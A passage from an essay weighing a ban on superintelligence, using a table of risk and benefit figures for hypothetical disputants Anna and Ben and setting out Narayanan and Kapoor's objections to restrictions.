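| As above | 80 million | 1,080 million | 100 million | Anna |
| The ban removes the whole 2% risk | 160 million | 2,160 million | 100 million | Both |
| People could stop 19 in 20 such disasters before anyone died | 4 million | 54 million | 100 million | Neither |
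| AI would save only 5 million lives a year | 80 million | 1,080 million | 50 million | Both |

New evidence about the risk, its reversibility or the losses from delay could therefore lead Anna and Ben to agree. But if the original figures are right, their disagreement is only about values and would end only if those values changed.

Narayanan and Kapoor would reject the whole calculation. They doubt that anyone can estimate the 2%, and they think a ban could make catastrophe more likely, for instance by leaving control of AI with a few organisations whose failure would affect everyone. They also hold that a liberal state should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of beliefs that reasonable people can reject, so someone could accept Anna's arithmetic and still oppose the ban. But a government that allows superintelligence is also betting on how dangerous it is, even if it refuses to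 estimate the risk.

Kapoor and Narayanan ask supporters of restrictions where they would stop, and whether they would also license every new model or limit where researchers may travel. Supporters could fairly ask them how much AI's trajectory would have to change before policymakers should change course. Kapoor and Narayanan's essay advises policymakers to be ready to do so but doesn't say how large a change would be enough. The two have since agreed that the arrival of strong AGI would mean their view had failed, but anyone who wants to ban superintelligence would want to act before then.
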